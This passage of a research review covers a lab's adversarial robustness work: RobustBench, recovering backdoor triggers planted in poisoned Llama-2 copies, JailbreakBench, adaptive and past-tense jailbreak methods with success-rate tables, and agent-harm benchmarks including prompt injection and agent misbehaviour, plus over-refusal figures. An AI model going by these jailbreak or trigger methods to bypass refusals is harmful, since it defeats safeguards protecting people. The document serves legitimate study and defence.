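GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes, and its advantage was greatest for large perturbations. At 8/255, two-step training did slightly better without it. A stronger set of attacks lowered the GradAlign figures to 44.5% and 20.6%, so even careful PGD testing had overestimated robustness. GradAlign also made one-step training about three times slower. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that comparing the network's outputs instead of its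 gradients halved GradAlign's training time and improved the results. They then found that adding noise to the training images was enough to prevent the collapse without either comparison.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy when nobody is attacking, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) showed for images degraded by blur, noise or fog in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. On CIFAR-10, training with a pixel-change limit of ε = 1/255 raised accuracy on such images from about 75% to 82.7%, while the usual 8/255 brought no gain. Limiting changes by perceived similarity instead raised it to 84.1%, though gains on a subset of ImageNet were only about one percentage point. Pixel limits don't suit bank records, so in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and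 colleagues (2023) gave the attacker a dollar budget for changes such as buying a new email address. They trained a neural network against these attacks and passed its representation of the data to decision-tree models, which banks often prefer. One fraud detector's accuracy under a $10 attack rose from 53.9% to 78.5%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by about two points.

### RobustBench

When the lab helped launch RobustBench, researchers had already written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing them by running the same strong attack on every model and publishing a ranking. The team included researchers from Tübingen and Princeton.

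The standard attack, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and the last is Square Attack. The main rankings allow changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Other rankings cover common corruptions or limit the total size of the change.

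A single standard attack can compare models fairly only if they do not interfere with it, so Croce and colleagues excluded three kinds of defence. If a model's gradients are generally zero, gradient attacks fail even though the model may be no more robust. Models that make random choices can classify the same image differently each time, which makes gradients noisy and robust accuracy harder to define. Models that solve an optimisation problem for every input make gradients very slow or difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues accepted that these exclusions could bias the ranking, but preferred reliable scores to accepting every defence. They promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

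New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the team itself can run the attack. A model can appear temporarily without that copy, marked as unverified.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. Square Attack had lowered the figure by more than 10% beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, a sign that the gradients were misleading. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points cut it further, to 7.4%. Since then, AutoAttack has issued a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieve. The RobustBench ranking shows the lowest figure from any known attack, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations.

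In 2021 the RobustBench ranking covered more than 120 evaluations, and the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% robust accuracy. RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). RobustBench lists only robust models, so *VanillaBench* adds ordinary ones for comparison. Recent robust models are closer than early ones to ordinary models' accuracy on clean images, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. A high rank shows robustness only to the kinds of change the benchmark tests, and Croce and colleagues warned that it does not guarantee safety in real use.

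### Finding planted triggers in language models

Random search needs only a score to optimise, so it works on text as well as images. The lab used it as a contestant in a competition that a team at ETH Zurich ran at the SaTML 2024 conference. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe the task in *Competition Report*. The organisers trained five copies of the language model Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that a secret string, different for each copy, would switch the refusals off. Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers to a set of harmful questions as unsafe as possible, according to a scoring model.

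The lab started with random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each replacement that made the model's answers less safe. With about 32,000 possible tokens per position, there are more than 10²² strings of five tokens, so the search needed a shorter list of candidates. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model and changes during training. The lab reasoned that tokens in a secret string would appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings would have changed the most.

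All five models came from the same original model, so their embeddings could be compared. For each model, the lab made four lists, one for each of the other models, of the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between the two. It kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. For two models that tended to refuse in the same words, the lab also used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely.

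The lab came first among 12 valid entries. The scoring model gave lower numbers to less safe answers, and the lab's total over the five models was −33.4, compared with −29.7 for the runner-up, −37.7 for the planted strings and +12.0 for no string. On one model, the lab's string worked better than the planted one but shared no tokens with it, so a successful search may not reveal what the attacker planted. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer who suspects a model is unlikely to have several copies, each poisoned differently in training, to compare.

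### JailbreakBench

Jailbreaks are harder to compare than attacks on images because there is no fixed limit on the input and no correct label to check. By early 2024, researchers were using different judges, calculating costs in incompatible ways and often withholding their prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offered a common test, borrowing much of the approach and the website's code from RobustBench.

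The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of them and took the others from earlier collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for help with charity fraud is paired with a request to describe businesses that have committed it. The counterparts test whether a model refuses harmless requests, although some are borderline and companies might disagree about whether a model should answer them. Llama-2 declined more than 60% of them, while Vicuna, another open model, declined only 9%. The team flags any model or defence that declines more than 90%, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look safe.

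A public archive stores each attack's prompts, the model's answers, the judge's decisions and details such as the number of queries. Other researchers can use it to check a reported success rate or test a new defence against the same prompts.

To choose the judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and answers. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. The team added 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones and compared six judges with the majority verdict. A rule that searched for set phrases matched the verdict only 56.0% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for safety screening, missed 60.9% of harmful answers. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B matched the verdict most often, at 90.3% and 90.7%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.

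The leaderboard accepts attacks with any level of access to the model, though the original rules did not let attackers edit the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer. Of the first four attacks listed, the lab's own, which uses random search, had the highest average success rate. The first defence scores are weaker evidence because the team reused prompts that had worked on undefended models, and an attack adapted to each defence could succeed more often.

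A hundred behaviours is a small sample. If they had been chosen at random, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Chao and colleagues put more weight on quality than on size, since earlier collections contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil, but said they might add more datasets. The judge also introduces error. It disagrees with the experts on roughly one answer in eleven, which is enough to change the ranking of attacks with similar scores. The team bars entrants from using the judge to develop their methods, checks suspicious entries by hand, and is open to replacing the judge.

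Publishing working jailbreaks could help people who want to misuse a model. Chao and colleagues replied that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could find most of the information requested, and that developers could train models on the archive to resist such prompts. They also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication. The search-engine argument is the weakest of these today because models can now do much more than retrieve information.

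Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the benchmark's prompts, behaviours or judging instructions. Those uses date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how many people rely on it now. The four models it first covered, Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. The team promised to add newer models and retest closed ones periodically, but the original scores are now mainly useful for comparing attack methods.

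## How well did language models' refusals and AI agents hold up in the lab's tests?

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, needs little further training to act as an assistant. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this model in 46.3% of comparisons with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had compiled by hand, and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. Putting examples in the prompt mostly worked less well than fine-tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave base models three sample answers and scored them on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation.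 Llama-3-8B scored 5.75, compared with 7.86 for Meta's own fine-tuned version. When both methods used the same high-quality examples, they did about equally well on the first question of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Refusal training also uses a limited set of examples, and the lab's attacks in 2024 tested whether the refusals extend to requests worded differently.

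### Adaptive jailbreaks

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tried 50 harmful requests on the leading models of the time. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The attack success rate was 100% on every model they listed, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

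The attack began with a written template that surrounded each request with instructions discouraging refusal. If a model's token probabilities were available, the team also added a string of characters and improved it by random search, which the lab also used for its image attack and its win at SaTML. They kept changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A string that worked for an easy request was often a good starting point for a harder one.

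Each model needed a different approach. The template alone was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the Llama models also needed random search. R2D2, which its developers had adversarially trained against an earlier gradient-based attack, was very sensitive to a template containing an example of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities for its Claude models, but its interface let users write the beginning of the model's answer, which made a search unnecessary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team reused an attack developed on GPT-4 Turbo. A tester who tried only one of these methods could easily have concluded that several of the models were robust.

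It is harder to say how much better this was than earlier attacks, because the earlier figures came from other sets of requests and sometimes from other judges. The best of them included 30% for Llama-2-13B and 61% for Claude 2.0. The team also read all the answers and found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted several of Claude 2.1's as harmful, so the 100% for that model is too high. The random search could restart up to ten times, although once was usually enough, so a single try would succeed less often than these rates suggest.

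In 2025, other researchers designed adaptive attacks against 12 newer defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

### The past-tense attack

A much simpler attack also worked on many models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned harmful requests into questions about how people had done such things in the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the requests and added no special strings or extra instructions. They made 20 attempts at each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and counted the attack as successful on a request if any attempt worked. GPT-4 judged the results in the table unless the heading names Llama-3-70B.

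| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama-3-70B judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
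| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The two judges disagreed considerably, but by either measure the attack on GPT-4o was far more successful than a direct request. A single attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests. If all the requests had been equally easy to break, 20 independent attempts would have broken practically all of them, so the 12 that withstood every attempt must have been much harder. The attack worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on those about harassment, disinformation or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these harder kinds of request contain more words that reveal they are harmful. The attack was also less successful on very specific requests, such as one for a poem about a particular event.

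GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it resisted an established attack much better. In that attack, strings that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna bypassed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on 47% of requests and GPT-4o's on only 1%, according to the Llama-3 judge. OpenAI had apparently defended against the known attack without fixing the general weakness.

Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective than using the past tense on every model. The training data may have contained more refusals of future or hypothetical requests, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test these explanations. They found it curious that refusal training failed to carry over to the past tense, because it tends to carry over from one language to another.

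The o1 models reason at length before answering, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. The attack still worked, but the answers were often less useful to an attacker, for example general advice about writing an article instead of the article itself. The high success rates for these two models therefore overstate the harm. OpenAI also filtered requests before they reached the models, blocking an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

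Training on past-tense examples fixed the problem but increased over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests, with GPT-4 judging whether it succeeded, and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 borderline requests.

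| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mixture looks like the best compromise. It did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. With only 50 test requests, each one is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The experiment also covered just one kind of rewording, and developers have to know about a rewording before they can train against it.

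### What is known about newer models

In July 2026, Hajizadeh repeated the past-tense attack in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)* and found success rates of 20% on GPT-4o and 22% on GPT-4o mini. These are well below the original figures, but Hajizadeh made only one attempt per request, used 50 requests from another collection, and required two judges to agree that an answer was harmful. The fairest comparison is with the 57% success rate for a single attempt on GPT-4o in 2024, but the different requests and stricter judging make it impossible to tell whether the model had improved.

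Hajizadeh did not test past-tense rewording on newer models, and there seems to be no published retest on current ones. The nearest evidence comes from a more elaborate rewording that asks the model to investigate a harmful event as if it had already happened. This worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, whose refusals often cited the framing. Hajizadeh also showed these two models a harmful answer from GPT-4o, with criticism and a false low score, and asked them to improve it. They complied 52% and 48% of the time. It may be easier to get a model to improve a harmful answer than to write one, so these rates could exaggerate the weakness. They still suggest that the models had learned to recognise one framing rather than the underlying request.

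Developers report better results from their own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.04% of a varied set of jailbreaks, 3.9% of those in the public StrongREJECT test, and 1.0% of long, multi-step attacks. These figures reflect both the model's refusal training and the protections around the deployed model. xAI says it keeps updating the attacks.

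### AgentHarm

An AI agent can carry out a harmful request by searching the web, sending messages or running programs, whereas a chatbot only produces text. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents refuse such requests and, if they don't, whether they can complete them. The benchmark comes mainly from Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. EPFL was Andriushchenko's second affiliation, and Flammarion was not an author.

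AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each comes in four versions, with or without full details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. A task requires two to eight tools, all simulated, so an agent that sends an email doesn't contact anybody. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic to measure what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse. The team keeps 30% of the tasks private in case the public ones end up in training data.

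The main result is a harm score, which gives partial credit for each step the agent completes. In one fraud task, the agent has to find a seller of forged documents and order one by email. The scoring program checks that the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email places the order. Using fixed checks wherever possible makes the score less dependent on a judge than JailbreakBench's, although a check can miss an unusual approach that works.

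In 2024, many models carried out harmful tasks without any jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of them and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o scored 48.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.5%. A template adapted from the lab's chatbot attack raised GPT-4o's score to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 68.7%. The attack did not make the agents noticeably less competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% under attack on the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless versions.

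Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score under attack from 72.7% to 9.5% but barely changed Mistral Large 2's. The team had tuned the attack template without this instruction and noted that further work might produce a better template, so the 9.5% may understate GPT-4o's vulnerability.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested newer models on 176 AgentHarm tasks in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a harm score of 5.5% without a jailbreak. The table gives results for six other models, with and without a jailbreak prompt adapted from the lab's 2024 template.

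| Model | Harm score, direct request | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 55.9% |

The old template still worked very well on DeepSeek 3.2, whose refusals fell from 47.7% to zero. It made GPT-5 mini refuse more often, perhaps because the model recognised the template. These results don't measure how well the newer models would resist an attack designed for them. The scores also have a practical ceiling well below 100%, since the models scored about 59% to 83% on the harmless tasks.

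Small changes to the conversation can affect the results. Yildirim found that adding a short description of the user's job and hobbies generally lowered harm scores, but it also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on harmless tasks from 59.5% to 50.7%. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seven open-weight models had AgentHarm safety rates of 27.3% to 76.1% at the start of a session and 73.9% to 88.1% after a warm-up of 20 interactions. But some warm-ups lowered safety rates. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 65.3% to 49.4% when the warm-up contained only empty responses. AgentHarm normally gives an agent its task at the start of a conversation, so its scores may not predict how the same agent behaves later on.

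xAI has used AgentHarm, without jailbreaks, to test its own models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 14% of requests when reasoning and 4% when not. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30%, compared with a rounded 0% for harmful requests in ordinary chat. The chat requests came from a different dataset, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the 2024 finding that refusals learned in chat may not fully carry over to agents. The August card for Grok 4.6 gives no AgentHarm score. Elsewhere, the UK AI Security Institute includes the benchmark in Inspect, its public testing software, and Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark* ranks agents on a public leaderboard.

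### OS-Harm

AgentHarm's agents call simple simulated tools, whereas OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues released in 2025, tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It adds 150 safety tasks to OSWorld, an existing test of ordinary desktop work. *ORBIT* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents that builds on OS-Harm, describes its three categories:

- Misuse: the user asks for something harmful.
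- Prompt injection: the user's request is harmless, but material on the computer, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions.
- Misbehaviour: the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

Refusing the user's request can prevent only the first kind of harm. To prevent the other two, an agent has to do the user's legitimate task while ignoring the attacker or avoiding a serious mistake.

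Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used OS-Harm's recorded runs to study how to judge such agents. OS-Harm's own judge evaluates the record of what the agent did and said, but that record can lack evidence of harm. For example, an agent may send a confidential file to a mailing list without the record showing that the list includes an outsider. Setia and colleagues therefore built a second judge that inspects the computer afterwards without using the record.

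The researchers compared two judges, one that read the record of each run and one that inspected the computer, on 147 runs, 61 of which human labellers had marked as harmful. The judge reading the record caught 67% of the harmful runs, the judge inspecting the computer caught 64%, and together they caught 77%. The inspecting judge also flagged 14 of the 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the other judge. Some of those extra flags may have been correct, because the labellers had also worked from the record and could have missed harm visible only on the computer. Many of the harms that only the record revealed had left no trace on the computer, because the harm lay in obeying the instruction.

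There seem to be no published OS-Harm scores for the latest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *OS-Harm* in a database of benchmark results covers seven test subjects and marks the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that it can still distinguish between them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a newer test with a similar aim from April 2026, suggests that agents still have serious problems. It gave computer-using agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions, where the danger came from the surroundings or from the agent's own actions. Most agents failed more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 73.0% of the time alone and 92.7% as part of a team of agents, where splitting the work into smaller tasks hid the harm. The study found that the models' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later.

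### Memorised news articles

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, partly because its models could reproduce the newspaper's articles. In response, Joshua Freeman, Chloe Rippe, Edoardo Debenedetti and Maksym Andriushchenko tested how readily different models repeat news articles word for word in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024). Flammarion was not an author. They found that GPT and Claude models used refusals and output filters to avoid repeating articles. Once a simple prompt template bypassed the refusals, OpenAI's models repeated less memorised text than models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Larger models memorised more, especially those with over 100 billion parameters.
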